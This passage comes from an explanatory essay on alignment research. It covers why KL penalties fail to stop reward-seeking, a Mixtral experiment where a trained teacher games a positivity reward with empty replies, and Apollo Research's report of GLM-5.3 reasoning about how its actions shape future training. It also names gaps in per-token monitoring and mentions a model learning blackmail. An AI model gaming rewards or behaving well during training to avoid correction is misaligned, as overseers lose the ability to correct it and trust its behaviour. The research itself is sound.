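where π(x) is the probability that the new policy produces a run x, and β(x) is the probability that the original, or base, policy produces it. The penalty is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does, and infinite if it ever does something to which the base policy gives no probability at all.

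That last property gives less protection than it seems to, because an imitator seldom gives anything a probability of zero. Suppose the travel agents in the training data would never cancel a stranger's reservation. A model that has seen only some of their work can't be sure of this, and might give the action a probability of one in 10,000. A new policy that is certain to do it once would then get a penalty of about 13 bits, whereas the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the travel agents themselves.

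Cohen and colleagues show that for an ideal Bayesian imitator, this gap can allow almost any behaviour that earns a high reward. The imitator starts with some weight on every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person acts, and more weight on those that a shorter program can express.

1. Take any hypothesis about the person, and an event that has never happened, such as snow closing the line to Oxford. A second hypothesis says that she acts just as the first one predicts until it snows, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
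2. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the snow comes, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other.
3. The second program is longer, but not by much. It has to specify the event, the reward and a way of searching for good actions. If this takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. When it snows, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the person becoming a pure reward-seeker. A reward-trained agent can adopt that behaviour for a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

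The third step relies on "get as much reward as possible" being a short instruction, even if carrying it out is very hard. More training data helps little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They then looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The base model played a student in a written conversation, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged it to be. Over a 256-token conversation, the teacher's total departure from the base model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

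With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Keeping replies empty also left room for more of them, and the teacher dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more still. It used most of its budget early, because once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model itself predicted more, and continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

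A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to routinely do something that the base model would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 picked the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time and over the 10-nat one 85% of the time. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the average departure from the base model per token was smaller. Developers who monitor only the departure per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

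The experiment supports the claim that a model can adopt simple behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking is itself simple enough for this to apply, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem also concerns an imitator with unlimited computing power. A real network may not represent a general reward-seeker as a possibility, in which case the penalty would be more effective at preventing reward-seeking. That protection may weaken as models get better at planning.

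Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, one hypothesis might assign a probability of 0.9 to a travel agent booking the usual train and 0.1 to asking a colleague. Another might assign 0.7 and 0.1 to those actions, and 0.2 to cancelling a stranger's reservation. The lowest values are 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 the imitator asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent based on it would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

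### A model that reasons about its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research described behaviour that could have come from either imitation or reward. While reading transcripts of routine tests of Z.ai's newest model, they noticed that it sometimes considered how its actions might affect later training. For example, it might reason that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. The tests did not mention training. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Misaligned!*, this happened in about one or two runs per thousand.

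In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals would need the same reasoning to behave well during training and so avoid correction.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model came to think more about what its graders wanted. This is plausible because GLM-5.3 had a great deal of such training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai applied its previous recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. But their guess is based on transcripts from the finished model, which can't show when the habit began.

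Imitation could also explain why GLM-5.3 reasoned this way. People have written at length about AI systems that behave well in training to protect their goals, and a model that predicts what an AI under test would think might reproduce those ideas. Commenters quoted by thezvi doubted that the behaviour was new, and thezvi was reminded of the older Claude Opus 3. If earlier models did reason this way, GLM-5.3 could also have learned it from their outputs, as Gemini learned blackmail from its teacher.

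Researchers could decide between these explanations by running the same tests on GLM-5.3's base model, the version that had finished supervised training, and several versions from the reinforcement learning stage. The base model would need a prompt that gets it to reason like an agent, or it might score zero just because it was writing another kind of document. If the habit were already as common after supervised training as in the final model, reward could not be its source, and replacing the teacher's examples would show whether it came from another model. If the habit first appeared during reinforcement learning and then spread, Højmark and Newman's guess would look much stronger.

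Detecting such rare behaviour requires many runs. If it occurs in 1.5 of every thousand runs, researchers have a 22% chance of seeing no examples in 1,000 runs, so finding none would be weak evidence that it never occurs. In 10,000 runs they would expect about 15 examples.

An easier test would compare GLM-5.3 with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to ChinaTalk, successive models of one generation share a base model. If these two do, a large difference between them would suggest that the later post-training was responsible. The comparison would not show whether that training created the habit or made an existing one more common. To find out, researchers would also need access to the training runs, so they could check whether runs with this reasoning earned higher rewards than others on the same task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring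 which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

Such comparisons are possible when a developer publishes intermediate versions of a model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the open model Olmo 3. In this experiment, researchers teach versions from before and after reinforcement learning what their grader likes and what another authority likes, then check whose preferences they follow. Apollo and OpenAI had found a growing tendency to please the grader, but vigji did not find one in Olmo 3. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward, and the answer for GLM-5.3 has to come from its own training history.
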